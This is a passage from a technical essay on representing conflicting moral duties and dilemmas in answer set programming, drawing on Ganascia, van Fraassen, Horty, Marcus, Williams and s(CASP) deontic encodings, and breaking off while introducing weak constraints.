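unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

Here `worst(A,C)` means that C is the worst consequence of action A. An action can be just if some action on the list has a worse consequence, and unjust if some action has a milder one. When both conditions hold, the rules block each other, so the action is just in some answer sets and unjust in others.

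Ganascia's list of values makes both conditions hold. In the list, lying is worse than anything that the program does not explicitly rank below it, and the same rule applies to murder. Since the program ranks neither below the other, each counts as worse than the other. The worst consequence of telling the truth is the friend's murder, and the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself. Either answer can therefore be just or unjust, which makes four combinations. The agent gives every answer that is not unjust, and two constraints require it to give exactly one.

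| Telling the truth | Lying | What the agent does | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| just | unjust | tells the truth | yes |
| unjust | just | lies | yes |
| just | just | gives both answers | no |
| unjust | unjust | gives no answer | no |

(As printed, the constraint against giving two answers tests for `action` where the rules produce `act`, so it would remove nothing. This must be a slip, because otherwise the third combination would survive.)

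Ganascia reports that half of the answer sets contain the truth and the other half contain the lie. There are more than two answer sets because the list of actions also includes murder, which can be just or unjust in the same way, although nobody in the story is deciding whether to commit one. If the list contains only truth, lie and murder, the program has four answer sets, two for each reply.

Neither answer set contains a dilemma. In each, the agent's reply is just and the alternative is unjust, so the agent does nothing wrong. Someone who believes that the agent does wrong either way would expect the bottom row of the table, and someone who believes that either reply is acceptable would expect the row above it. The program generates both combinations but discards them because people give one answer to a question, a reason unrelated to ethics. The two remaining answer sets resemble the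 views of two advisers, each certain that the other is recommending an injustice.

To favour the lie, Ganascia adds a preference, `better(tell(P,lie),murder).` Murder is still worse than lying, but lying is no longer worse than murder. No action on the list has a worse consequence than telling the truth, so telling the truth cannot be just, and every answer set that contains it disappears. Ganascia stresses that the programmer has to add this preference without any general principle to justify it.

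The split between just and unjust doesn't require a conflict. Eating is one of Ganascia's sample actions, and by his values lying is worse than eating. Adding this preference ranks murder, lying and eating from worst to best. Both rules still apply to the lie because it is in the middle, so it can still be just or unjust. The constraint that the agent must reply removes the answer set with the unjust lie. Two rules that block each other will produce two answer sets whether or not any moral considerations conflict.

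Ganascia's program for Constant gives the same verdict without the added preference, since all its answer sets contain the lie. Its rule is that people do not deserve the truth if telling them would have a consequence worse than a lie. Murder is worse than a lie, so the murderer does not deserve the truth. The same list of values also makes a lie worse than a murder, but the rule only checks whether the consequence is worse than the lie. This one-way check builds in the preference that Ganascia had to state explicitly in the Aristotelian program.

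### Van Fraassen's account of "ought"

A philosophical theory of conflicting duties with the same structure is older than answer set programming. In 1973 Bas van Fraassen argued against the assumption, built into standard deontic logic, that duties never conflict, and he briefly sketched an alternative. It starts from a set of imperatives in force, such as "meet the friend" and "help the child". Every possible outcome has a score, which is the set of imperatives that it fulfils (the set itself and not the number of its members). Van Fraassen's definition of "ought" is then:

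> O*A* is true if and only if *A* holds in some possible outcome whose score is not included in the score of any possible outcome in which *A* fails.

The parent has three possible outcomes. Dinner has the score {meet}, the hospital has the score {help}, and staying at home has the empty score. O(meet), which says that the parent ought to meet the friend, is true because {meet} is not included in {help} or the empty set, the scores of the two outcomes in which the parent does not go to dinner. O(help) is true by the same comparison. O(meet ∧ help) is false because no possible outcome contains both. The parent has no duty to stay at home, since the empty score is included in both of the others.

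An "ought" can also follow from several imperatives together, as long as an agent can fulfil them all. Van Fraassen's example combines "Honour your father or your mother" with "Do not honour your mother". It seems to follow that you ought to honour your father, although neither imperative alone requires this. The definition gives the right result, because honouring only your father fulfils both imperatives, and no outcome in which you fail to honour him fulfils more than one.

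### Horty's two options

John Horty, in papers of 1994 and 2003 and in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), reconstructed this theory in default logic, which Raymond Reiter had introduced in 1980. A default has three parts, which one can write *a* : *b* / *c*. If *a* is established and *b* is consistent with everything one ends up concluding, then conclude *c*. The parent's first duty becomes

promised : meet / meet

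and the second is similar. An extension is a set of conclusions that applies as many defaults as it consistently can and contains nothing that the defaults, the facts and logic do not support. Reiter's standard example of a theory with two extensions concerns Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. One default makes Quakers pacifists and another makes Republicans non-pacifists, so he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other, as the account of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

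If every imperative becomes a default without a precondition, the extensions correspond to the largest sets of imperatives that an agent can fulfil together. These are also the scores in van Fraassen's theory that no other outcome improves on. His definition therefore comes to this: *A* ought to be so if *A* follows from at least one of these largest sets. Horty keeps this as one option and adds another:

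- **Conflict account:** O*A* if and only if *A* belongs to some extension.
- **Disjunctive account:** O*A* if and only if *A* belongs to every extension.

Assume for the moment that neither of the parent's duties overrides the other. The two accounts then give these results:

| | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| O(meet) | yes | no |
| O(help) | yes | no |
| O(¬meet) | yes | no |
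| O(meet ∨ help) | yes | yes |
| O(meet ∧ help) | no | no |

On the conflict account, the parent ought to go to dinner and also ought not to. The account avoids deontic explosion because it never combines conclusions from different extensions. On the disjunctive account, the parent has only a duty to do one thing or the other, and can comply with it.

On the conflict account, going to dinner is obligatory, but it isn't permissible by the usual definition, because the parent also ought not to go. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) describes how defenders of dilemmas can reply that an obligatory action is permissible from the point of view of the considerations that make it obligatory, even though other considerations forbid it. Extensions make this reply precise, because the prohibition on going to dinner holds only in the extension for the hospital, not in the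 extension for dinner.

In the parent's case, the disjunctive account makes neither going to dinner nor staying away obligatory, so it wrongly allows the parent to go to dinner and leave a sick child without help. This happens because the two defaults have equal standing, and Horty's book deals with it by letting some defaults take priority over others. If the duty to the child has priority, only the extension for the hospital remains, and under both accounts the parent ought to help the child. In Sophie's case neither duty has priority, so the accounts still differ. Under the conflict account she is obliged to save her son and obliged to save her daughter, while under the disjunctive account she is obliged only to save one of them. Horty argues that both accounts are workable, and that the known arguments against conflicting duties fail even for duties that take everything into account.

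### From extensions to answer sets

For programs whose rules have no "or" in the head, extensions and answer sets match one to one, as Gelfond and Lifschitz showed in later work. The translation goes rule by rule. What the body of a rule requires becomes the first part of a default, the opposite of whatever stands behind `not` becomes the middle part, and the head becomes the conclusion. Thus

`do(meet) :- promised, not -do(meet).`

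becomes the default promised : do(meet) / do(meet), because a statement is consistent with an extension exactly when the extension does not contain its negation. The two answer sets of the parent's program are therefore Horty's two extensions in another notation.

There are two practical differences. In default logic, one can state as a background truth that the parent cannot do both, and ordinary logic then derives that dinner excludes the hospital and that the hospital excludes dinner. An answer set program only applies its rules from body to head, so the programmer has to write both directions, and forgetting one of them had the sick child staying at home. The other difference is that an extension contains everything that follows logically from its members, while an answer set contains only simple statements and their strong negations. Both of the parent's extensions contain "meet or help",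 but neither answer set does. To find the disjunctive duty in the solver's output, a programmer has to give it a name:

```
keeps_one :- do(meet).
keeps_one :- do(help).
```

The atom `keeps_one` is then true in both answer sets, as the disjunctive account requires, which treats cautious consequences as obligations.

The conflict account needs no helper atom, but it changes the meaning of a brave consequence, which is a statement that is true in at least one answer set. Such a statement describes something the agent *may* do when answer sets represent permissible options, but something the agent *ought* to do on the conflict account. A solver computes a brave consequence such as `do(meet)` the same way in both cases, so the user has to know which kind of program produced it.

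### The same sets for an innocent choice

Imagine another evening, on which the parent has promised nothing and the child is well. A friend happens to be free for dinner, and the child would enjoy some help with a jigsaw puzzle. There is time for one of these, and the parent feels like doing something. A program for this evening needs one line:

```
1 {do(meet); do(help)} 1.
```

The program for the second evening, when the parent does no wrong either way, has two answer sets, {do(meet)} and {do(help)}. The program for the first evening includes the two duties, and the parent must either break a promise or neglect a sick child. Projecting its answer sets onto the actions gives the same two sets, so one cannot tell from the actions alone whether the parent faces a conflict between duties or a choice between permissible options.

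Horty's accounts do not fit the second evening. The conflict account would give the parent a duty to go to dinner and a conflicting duty to help with the puzzle. The disjunctive account would require one of the two, when the parent could just as well have gone to bed early. Both accounts were made for extensions that come from imperatives, and the choice rule contains none, so the mismatch is not a fault in either account. The choice rule's answer sets resemble those extensions because a choice rule is shorthand for mutually blocking rules.

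The two programs do behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the friend offers to have dinner in the hospital canteen, so that the parent can keep the promise and look after the child. We can represent this offer by deleting the two rules that make each action exclude the other. The program about duties then has a single answer set, in which the parent does both. The corresponding change for the innocent evening is to remove the upper bound from the choice rule. That program then has three answer sets (dinner, the puzzle, or both), so doing both is only an additional option. This experiment is close to Marcus's test for consistent rules. It reveals the duties, but it requires editing the program, so someone who has only the solver's output cannot perform it.

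### Recording the duty that went unfulfilled

A better repair is to put the missing information into the answer sets. The programmer states the duties separately from the actions and adds a rule that records every duty the agent fails to fulfil:

```
duty(meet) :- promised.
duty(help) :- ill.
unfulfilled(X) :- duty(X), not do(X).
```

In the program with two duties, the answer set for dinner now also contains `unfulfilled(help)`, and the one for the hospital contains `unfulfilled(meet)`. Adding the same three lines to the program for the innocent evening doesn't change its answer sets, because that program has no promise or illness to create a duty. The last rule uses `not do(X)` instead of `-do(X)`, so it also works in programs like the base program, whose answer sets don't contain `-do(X)` for actions the agent omits.

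If the answer sets cover everything the agent can do, we can use these atoms to define a conflict between two duties. The duties conflict if each is fulfilled in at least one answer set and no answer set fulfils both. The first condition is necessary because a duty can be unfulfilled in every answer set without conflicting with another. For example, if the restaurant had burned down, the parent could not keep the promise whatever happened with the child. These conditions match the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires that the agent be able to do each of the actions but not both.

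Such a record still does not separate a conflict from a dilemma. The atoms `unfulfilled(meet)` and `unfulfilled(help)` look equally serious, although missing dinner is plainly the lesser failure. Two further rules can express the difference:

```
overridden(meet) :- duty(meet), duty(help).
wrong(X) :- unfulfilled(X), not overridden(X).
```

The answer set for the hospital now contains an unfulfilled duty but no `wrong` atom, while the answer set for dinner contains `wrong(help)`. The parent can therefore act without doing wrong, which makes the situation a conflict but not a dilemma. For Sophie, no rule would make either duty override the other, so both of her answer sets would contain a `wrong` atom and the output would describe a dilemma in the strict sense.

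The `not` in the last rule introduces a risk, however. If a programmer doesn't know which of two duties matters more and writes no rule about it, the program derives a wrong in both answer sets, just as it would for a genuine dilemma. Sayre-McCord distinguishes the two cases. In what he calls an epistemic dilemma, people cannot tell which action is right, so they risk doing wrong whatever they choose, but one of the actions may still be right. Sartre's student may have been in that position, unsure how much use he would be to the army. A program could use a separate atom for pairs of duties whose ranking nobody has settled, and derive a wrong only where the programmer has stated that neither duty overrides the other.

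### Regret, apology and guilt

The `unfulfilled` atom has a counterpart in what philosophers call moral residue, or a moral remainder, which is what a duty may leave behind when somebody does not act on it. In an influential 1965 essay, Bernard Williams compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Discovering that two beliefs cannot both be true weakens at least one of them. Someone who learns that Nixon was not a pacifist has no reason to go on half-believing that he was. But a desire that a person decides not to satisfy can persist as regret for what they missed. Williams thought that duties resemble desires in this respect, so a duty may survive the decision not to act on it. Like van Fraassen, he also rejected the principle that a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both.

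If Williams is right, the parent's case differs from Nixon's in one respect. The two extensions about Nixon are rival descriptions of one man, and at least one is false. The parent's two extensions may both state real duties, so discarding one would lose something true. An answer set for the hospital that contains only `do(help)` and `-do(meet)` likewise omits the duty to meet, and the `unfulfilled` atom restores it.

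Marcus, writing in 1980, also held that guilt can be appropriate in a dilemma even though the person could not avoid failing one duty. She argued that this guilt gives people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. A parent, for example, might be slower to make firm dinner plans when a child is unwell. A program could similarly search for earlier decisions that leave no duty unfulfilled, but it would need a record of the unfulfilled duties to do so.

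Literature has supplied the most persuasive evidence for moral residue. Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to free his troops from the anger of the goddess Artemis. Sayre-McCord, who rejects dilemmas, observes that the more easily Agamemnon makes this choice, the more readily people judge him to be vicious. People would likewise think less of Sophie if she came through her choice undamaged. If guilt is the fitting response to both available actions, and guilt is fitting only when someone has done wrong, then both actions are wrong and genuine dilemmas exist.

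Those who deny dilemmas can accept that the feelings remain but deny that they show wrongdoing. Sayre-McCord counts a situation as a genuine dilemma only if whatever the person does is wrong in a way that justifies blame or guilt. A broken promise can call for an explanation, an apology or compensation without being wrong in this way. The parent owes the friend at the restaurant an apology for disappointing a legitimate expectation, but was right to go to the hospital and has nothing to feel guilty about. Sayre-McCord also cites Adam Smith, who wrote that Oedipus and others who offend in ignorance have something to atone for although they are not in the least guilty. Williams himself later described a similar case, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander would feel.

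In the program, this reply amounts to keeping `unfulfilled` and `wrong` apart, and it seems right for the parent's evening. An apology is due for every unfulfilled duty, including one that another duty overrides, so the programmer can write:

```
owes_apology(X) :- unfulfilled(X).
```

The reply is less convincing for Sophie. No stronger duty overrides the one she fails to fulfil, so her guilt is harder to explain as misplaced regret over a right decision. Opponents of dilemmas therefore argue that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other. To make this plausible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which two people are drowning and a bystander can save only one. Few would accuse the bystander of doing wrong, whichever person they saved.

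How much this case supports the opponents depends on what the bystander owed each stranger. Sayre-McCord agrees that choosing among equally needy people is no dilemma, provided none of them has a particular claim on the chooser's help. Unlike the drowning strangers, Sophie's children have such a claim on their mother. The opponents still have to show that two such claims merge into a single duty to save one child when she cannot satisfy both. They cannot show this with the bystander's case, because it involves no such claims.

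A programmer who writes down Sophie's choice has to take a side on this point. With one duty for each child, the program needs these lines:

```
duty(save(son)).
duty(save(daughter)).
1 {do(save(son)); do(save(daughter))} 1.
```

Together with the rule for unfulfilled duties, they give two answer sets, each of which records a duty that she has failed to fulfil. The opponent of dilemmas would replace the two duties with a single one, `duty(save_one)`, and add two rules that make saving either child count as fulfilling it:

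```
do(save_one) :- do(save(son)).
do(save_one) :- do(save(daughter)).
```

Sophie's options are the same as before, and there are again two answer sets, but neither of them now contains an unfulfilled duty.

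## When a program of duties has no answer set

A programmer can also write each duty as a hard constraint, which allows no exceptions. Adding `:- not do(meet).` and `:- not do(help).` to the base program leaves the case of the parent with a dinner date and a sick child with no answer set, because each of the four candidates violates at least one constraint.

| Candidate | What it violates |
|---|---|
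| { } | both duties |
| {do(meet)} | the duty to the child |
| {do(help)} | the duty to the friend |
| {do(meet), do(help)} | the limit on the parent's time |

When a program has no answer set, clingo prints UNSATISFIABLE without an explanation. The user cannot see that going to the hospital would break only a dinner promise, while staying at home would also leave the child without help. The user also cannot tell whether the duties caused the result, because several unrelated faults produce the same output.

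### A solution in which nothing happens

It is easy to confuse a program that has no answer set with one whose only answer set is empty. Suppose the parent is the one who is ill, and must keep away from both the friend and the child:

```
{do(meet); do(help)}.
:- do(meet).
:- do(help).
```

The only answer set is { }, in which the parent stays in bed and obeys both prohibitions. Doing nothing satisfies any number of prohibitions on acting, as long as the choice rule allows it, but no option is guaranteed to satisfy several duties to act. An empty answer set can also mean that nothing is required, as with the single rule `do(meet) :- promised.` when nobody has promised anything.

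Neither kind of program has any brave consequences, so a user who checks only which actions occur in some answer set cannot tell them apart. They differ in their cautious consequences, which include every action for the program with the two duties and no action for the program for the infectious parent. If "cautious" means obligatory and "brave" means permitted, the parent with the sick child is obliged to go to the hospital and not permitted to go. Standard deontic logic rules this out by requiring at least one acceptable world.

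A third possibility existed in the early years of the field. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added strong negation to logic programs, which made it possible for a program to contradict itself. The parent's program does so if the programmer writes the duties as rules without exceptions:

```
promised.
ill.
do(meet) :- promised.
do(help) :- ill.
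-do(help) :- do(meet).
-do(meet) :- do(help).
```

These lines imply that the parent both goes to dinner and does not go. Under the 1991 definition, such a program had one answer set, which contained every atom and its strong negation. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner disregard this inconsistent answer set in *Answer Set Programming* (2009), so for them the program has none. The program `p :- not p.` contains no such contradiction, but it has no answer set under either definition.

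| Program | "Obligatory" (cautious) | "Permitted" (brave) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the empty answer set | no action | no action |
| No answer set | everything | nothing |
| Contradiction, 1991 convention | everything | everything |

The 1991 convention let users distinguish a contradiction from other failures. But as moral advice, its single answer set is no better than having none, since it requires the parent to do everything and to refrain from everything.

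### A debt, a doll and a volunteer

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming*, discuss a person who owes a friend ten dollars tonight but has just gambled everything away. With the debt as a hard constraint, the case looks like this:

```
broke.
{pay}.
:- broke, pay.
:- not pay.
```

There is no answer set, although there is only one duty and nothing competes with it. The gambler simply can't pay.

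In another case, the duties belong to different people. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, imagines that Sally has promised her daughter a Cabbage Patch doll for her birthday and that Frank has made the same promise to his daughter. Both birthdays are tomorrow, and the only shop in town that sells the dolls has one left. A program for the two of them could read:

```
{buys(sally); buys(frank)}.
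:- buys(sally), buys(frank).
:- not buys(sally).
:- not buys(frank).
```

This is the parent's program with the names changed. But nobody in it faces a conflict of duties in the sense used so far, because Sally and Frank can each keep their promise, though they can't both do so. McConnell argues that such interpersonal conflicts are less of a problem for a moral theory than a conflict within one person, partly because no one person can choose a joint action by several people. Merging several people's duties into one program loses this distinction.

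The fault can also lie in a rule that looks harmless. Suppose a village volunteer helps everyone who does not help themselves:

```
person(ann).
person(volunteer).
helps(volunteer,X) :- person(X), not helps(X,X).
```

The rule causes no problem when applied to Ann. For the volunteer, it becomes `helps(volunteer,volunteer) :- not helps(volunteer,volunteer).`, which has the same form as `p :- not p.` In ordinary logic, this would imply that the volunteer helps herself. But an answer set can include that statement only if a rule supports it, and the only rule that could do so stops applying once the statement is true. The whole program therefore has no answer set, not even one in which Ann gets help.

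Hard constraints work by the same mechanism. As Eiter and colleagues explain, one can replace the constraint `:- do(meet), do(help).` with a "killing clause":

```
falsity :- not falsity, do(meet), do(help).
```

If the parent does both things, the clause becomes a loop and eliminates the candidate. Otherwise it has no effect. An accidental loop therefore acts as an unintended constraint.

### The trolley with the numbers reversed

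An incomplete list of options can also leave a program without answer sets. The 2015 trolley program requires the agent either to throw the switch or to push the person off the bridge. Berreby and colleagues note that throwing the switch becomes impermissible if the numbers are reversed, with five people on the side track and one on the main track. They don't say what then happens to the program as a whole, but readers can work it out from the rules.

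| Action | Killed | Saved | Result under double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | five on the side track | one on the main track | impermissible, because the harm exceeds the good |
| Push | one from the bridge | one on the main track | impermissible, because the death is the means |
| Do nothing | one on the main track | nobody | the choice rule does not offer it |

The push passes the proportionality test, since one death prevents one death. It is still impermissible because it uses the person's body to stop the train, as in the original scene. The constraint against impermissible actions eliminates both candidates, and the choice rule supplies no others, so the program has no answer set.

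This is an easy case, in which the agent should leave both the switch and the person on the bridge alone. Changing the choice rule's lower bound from 1 to 0 gives the program a single answer set, in which the agent does that. Someone who took the original program's lack of an answer set for a moral dilemma would mistakenly conclude that the agent does wrong whatever happens.

### A maxim that fails Kant's test

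In the Kantian part of his program about lying to a murderer, Ganascia eliminates answer sets on purpose. Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims, or personal rules of conduct, that everyone could adopt. Ganascia represents this with a rule that gives everybody whatever maxim "I" adopt, and with a test of the society that results. With shorter names, the rules are:

```
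maxim(P,S) :- maxim(i,S).
untrust(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trust(P) :- not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- not trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

Ganascia describes an ideal society as one in which it is possible to trust at least one person. The fourth rule reverses this by making the world ideal if somebody is *not* trusted. If I adopt the maxim of telling the truth, everyone tells the truth, everyone is trusted, and the last line discards the answer set. If I adopt the maxim of lying, nobody is trusted and the answer set survives. Under the printed rules, one should therefore lie. Removing the `not` from the fourth rule swaps the two results, which then match Ganascia's conclusion that one must tell the truth, even to the murderer.

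If a programmer uses the corrected rule and adds the fact `maxim(i,lie).` to test only the maxim of lying, the program has no answer set. This time the lack of an answer set is useful, because it shows that the maxim failed. It does not mean that the speaker faces a dilemma, since telling the truth would pass. The test is also fairly lenient. When Ganascia adds a man called Peter who lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder, the society still passes because other people remain trustworthy.

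If the program allows either maxim but also has a constraint against any reply that gets a friend killed, the Kantian test eliminates the lie and the new constraint eliminates the truth. This is a real conflict between a duty of honesty and a duty to protect the friend, but clingo reports UNSATISFIABLE, as it did for the failed maxim.

### Must moral rules always yield a decision?

Ganascia proposes that a system of maxims should be acceptable only if it has an answer set. In every situation, at least one decision should obey the rules and preserve a society in which people can trust somebody. He presents this requirement as a way to extend Kant's project to rules that have exceptions, and as work still to be done.

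Marcus's test of 1980 asks for much less. Her definition, which McConnell quotes, calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. To compare the two proposals, let the parent's duties depend on the situation:

```
:- promised, not do(meet).
:- ill, not do(help).
```

Together with the base program, these constraints give the following results.

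| Situation | Answer sets, showing only actions |
|---|---|
| No promise, child well | { }, {do(meet)}, {do(help)} |
| Promise, child well | {do(meet)} |
| No promise, child ill | {do(help)} |
| Promise, child ill | none |

The rules pass Marcus's test, because there could be a world in which children never fall ill on evenings when their parents have made plans. They fail Ganascia's test because of the last row. McConnell accepts that Marcus has shown such rules to be consistent, but doubts that inconsistency was all that worried Kant, Mill and Ross. His example is a defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures secret and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The lawyer could satisfy both requirements in a world without perjury, but not once the client has lied under oath. McConnell says a theory cannot guide action in such a case, because it recommends two incompatible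 actions.

Ganascia's condition addresses this complaint. In the parent's case, the programmer could sensibly meet it by writing an exception into the promise, so that the promise binds only while the child is well. The last row would then contain {do(help)}. For Sophie, no exception in favour of either child would be justified, so the only way to meet the condition is to replace her two duties with a single duty to save one of the children. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas will therefore reject the condition. Some theories generate dilemmas and others do not, and McConnell locates the whole dispute in the disagreement about which of these is a defect.

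Ganascia's condition is laborious to check because it covers every situation, and ten independent facts already produce 1,024 situations. Eiter and colleagues note that deciding whether a program without variables has any answer set is NP-complete. As a shortcut, Ganascia suggests checking for local stratification, since a locally stratified program without constraints or strong negation has exactly one answer set. A program is locally stratified if one can arrange its individual statements in layers so that each `not` refers to a lower layer than the head of its rule, and no positive condition refers to a higher layer than the head. The rule "refuse a request today if you did not refuse one yesterday" qualifies, since each day's refusal depends only on an earlier day. The volunteer's rule fails because `helps(volunteer,volunteer)` would have to be in a layer below itself.

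This shortcut protects against loops but not against conflicts. The six-line program in which the parent both goes to dinner and does not go contains no `not`, so it is trivially stratified, yet it has no answer set. Hard constraints can also leave a program without an answer set. They amount to killing clauses, so a program that includes Ganascia's demand for an ideal world is not locally stratified. His maxims alone could be locally stratified, but then they would yield one answer set, which the demand for trust might still eliminate. Stratification also rules out the donor's choice between charities, which requires more than one answer set.

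### Finding the duties that clash

To find out why a program of duties has no answer set, a programmer can give each duty a switch and see which ones matter. The facts `duty(meet).` and `duty(help).` list the duties, and a single constraint then enforces whichever ones are on:

```
:- duty(D), on(D), not do(D).
```

Suppose the parent also has a duty to phone the grandmother, which takes a minute and interferes with nothing. One pass through the list isolates the problem:

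1. With all three duties on, there is no answer set.
2. Switch off the phone call. There is still no answer set, so the call is not needed for the clash and stays off.
3. Switch off the dinner. An answer set appears, so the dinner is part of the clash and goes back on.
4. Switch off the hospital. An answer set appears again, so the hospital goes back on too.

The two duties still on form a minimal clashing set. Together they leave no answer set, but removing either restores one. Leaving the irrelevant duties off in step 2 matters when there is more than one clash. If the parent has also promised to be in two places tomorrow morning, switching off one duty at a time and restoring it before trying the next never produces an answer set, because the other clash remains. The procedure finds one of the clashes, and a second run without those duties finds the other.

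A minimal clashing set can have more than two members. Someone with three errands and time for only two can do any pair of them, so checking the duties in pairs finds no conflict. The minimal clashing set contains all three errands.

The method relies on the duties being constraints. Removing a constraint can only add answer sets, but removing an ordinary rule or fact can also eliminate them. For example, the program consisting of `p.` and `p :- not p.` has one answer set, but removing the fact `p.` leaves none.

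One can apply the procedure to the cases so far by switching off only the moral requirements and leaving the constraints about what is possible, such as the limit on the parent's time, in force. It then gives these results:

| Program | Minimal clashing set |
|---|---|
| Parent | the duty to the friend and the duty to the child |
| Sally and Frank | Sally's promise and Frank's promise |
| Gambler | the duty to pay |
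| Lying as the only maxim | the demand for trust |
| Trolley, numbers reversed | the ban on impermissible actions |
| Volunteer | the empty set, since there are no duties to switch off |

The number of clashing duties distinguishes the parent from the gambler and from the volunteer, but it doesn't distinguish the parent from Sally and Frank, or the gambler from the trolley. Someone has to read the rules to tell those cases apart. People can normally obey two prohibitions by doing nothing, so a clash made up only of prohibitions suggests that the choice rule has left out the option of doing nothing. The trolley program produces such a clash if the programmer writes a separate ban for each action. The clashing set then consists of "do not push" and "do not throw the switch", which looks like a conflict between two duties.

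### Repairing a program without solutions

Other methods produce a usable answer without first finding what went wrong. CR-Prolog, an extension of answer set programming that Marcello Balduccini and Michael Gelfond introduced in 2003, has special rules that apply only when the ordinary rules have no answer set, and it uses no more of them than necessary. A programmer could use one such rule to excuse a duty. The parent's program would then have two answer sets, one that excuses the dinner and one that excuses the hospital. The program would excuse neither duty on an evening without a conflict.

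Barceló and Bertossi use a similar idea for databases in *Logic Programs for Querying Inconsistent Databases*. When a database violates its constraints, they consider every version that repairs it with minimal changes. They compute these repairs as stable models and accept an answer to a query only if it holds in all of them. In the parent's case, this method would keep the duty to phone the grandmother, which is in every repair, and accept neither of the clashing duties.

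Automatic repair can be dangerous when a program has no answer set for some reason other than a conflict between duties. If the reversed trolley program had a repair rule that excused impermissible actions, it would excuse one of the two actions on its list. The agent would then push one person to their death to save one other, or kill five to save one, when it only had to stand still.

Some researchers have instead changed what counts as a solution. In a paraconsistent semantics, a statement can be both true and false without everything else following from it. The six-line program would then have a solution containing both `do(meet)` and `-do(meet)`, and the same pair for the hospital, but no duty to sell the house. Semi-equilibrium semantics, which Giovanni Amendola, Thomas Eiter and colleagues developed, deals with loops. It allows a solution to assume a statement that no rule supports,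 and keeps these assumptions to a minimum. Under this semantics the volunteer's program has a solution, which assumes that she helps herself and Ann gets her help. The parent's program with hard constraints still has none, because no assumption can make the parent do both things and not do both. Running this semantics on a failed program is therefore one way to tell a loop from a clash.

### Writing obligations as constraints

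Gupta and colleagues base their encoding of deontic logic on hard constraints. They write "it is obligatory that p" as `:- not p.` and "p is forbidden" as `:- not -p.` because a constraint can check whether p holds but cannot derive p. An obligation to pay a parking fine, for example, should not let a program derive that the driver paid. Their solver, s(CASP), works backwards from a query through the rules and can print the chain of reasons for its answer.

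The axiom that obligations never conflict is counted as satisfied because no answer set contains both `p` and `-p`. But a programmer can write both `:- not p.` and `:- not -p.` in the same program. The program then has no answer set, and the axiom holds only because there is no answer set in which it could fail.

Plain constraints also cannot describe a duty that somebody has already broken, since the fact of the violation eliminates every answer set. Gupta and colleagues therefore write an obligation that might be broken as a loop with an exit. They apply this to a well-known puzzle by Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. In standard deontic logic it follows that he ought to tell them and also that he ought not to. Their version is:

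```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The fact in the last line gives `-go` independent support, so the loop in the first line no longer applies. Only the third line still constrains Jones, requiring him not to tell the neighbours that he is coming. The contradiction is gone, and the program gives sensible guidance to someone who has already failed in one duty, which standard deontic logic could not do.

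However, the first duty then has almost no effect. When Gupta and colleagues leave it open what Jones does, they find two admissible worlds. In one he goes and tells the neighbours, and in the other he does neither, so he is free to stay at home. The duty to go rules out only three other worlds, all of which leave it undecided whether he goes. In a program where every action is either definitely done or definitely not done, deleting this duty would change nothing.

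Two clashing obligations get the same treatment. For Sartre's student, Gupta and colleagues write:

```
join :- not stay, not join.
stay :- not join, not stay.
:- stay, join.
```

With `join` and `stay` left open, there are two answer sets, one for each course of action, and the dilemma is considered resolved. But the first two lines are the same constraint written twice. Each eliminates only the candidate in which the student neither joins nor stays, so deleting one of them doesn't change the answer sets. The student's duty to fight and his duty to his mother have become a single duty to do one or the other, as on Horty's disjunctive account. Opponents of dilemmas might welcome this, but their view is built into the program as an assumption, so the program provides no argument for it. The programmer also has to know about the clash beforehand, because if the two duties are written as plain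 constraints, there is again no answer set.

Cancelling a constraint works best for genuine exceptions. One of the puzzles in the paper combines a rule against eating with one's fingers with a rule that one must eat asparagus that way. When asparagus is served, the general rule lapses and nobody has done anything wrong. Gupta and colleagues use the same device for the gambler, whose inability to pay cancels the constraint to pay. Inability to pay would also cancel the constraint for someone whose money had been stolen, although most people would blame only the gambler.

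Their longest example, about a borrowed car, does record failures. Jones must return the car by noon, and illness is an excuse. If he falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, the answer set contains the atom `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If he oversleeps instead and returns it at 14:00, nothing supports that atom except the loop, so there is no answer set. In this program, having no answer set has yet another meaning, that somebody has broken a duty without an excuse.

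The record is not quite reliable, because the same atom represents both the excuse and the failure. The rule for illness derives `fail_to_return_by_noon` whenever Jones falls ill before noon, so the program records him as late even if he returns the car at 11.

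## Ranking duties with weak constraints

If a programmer writes the parent's two duties as hard constraints, no answer set survives. Weak constraints let the program keep both the duties and its answer sets. A weak constraint describes something that should not happen and puts a cost on it, and the solver then looks for the answer sets with the lowest costs. In the base program, where the parent can go to dinner, take the child to hospital or do neither, the duties become:

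```
:~ not do(help). [1@2]
:~ not do(meet). [1@1]
```

The sign `:~` takes the place of `:-`. In the brackets, the number before the `@` is the weight and the number after it is the level. Leaving the child without help therefore costs 1 at level 2, and missing the dinner costs 1 at level 1. Higher levels are more important, and a weak constraint without a stated level belongs to level 0. Clingo also has a statement that collects the costs in one place and means the same:

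```
#minimize { 1@2 : not do(help); 1@1 : not do(meet) }.
```

A `#maximize` statement reverses the sign of every weight. Maximizing the total weight of the duties the parent fulfills gives the same ranking as minimizing the total weight of the duties the parent breaks.

### Comparing costs level by level

Let C_l(S) be the total weight of the violations in answer set S at level l. By the definition of Calimeri and colleagues, an answer set S′ beats S if there is a level l for which

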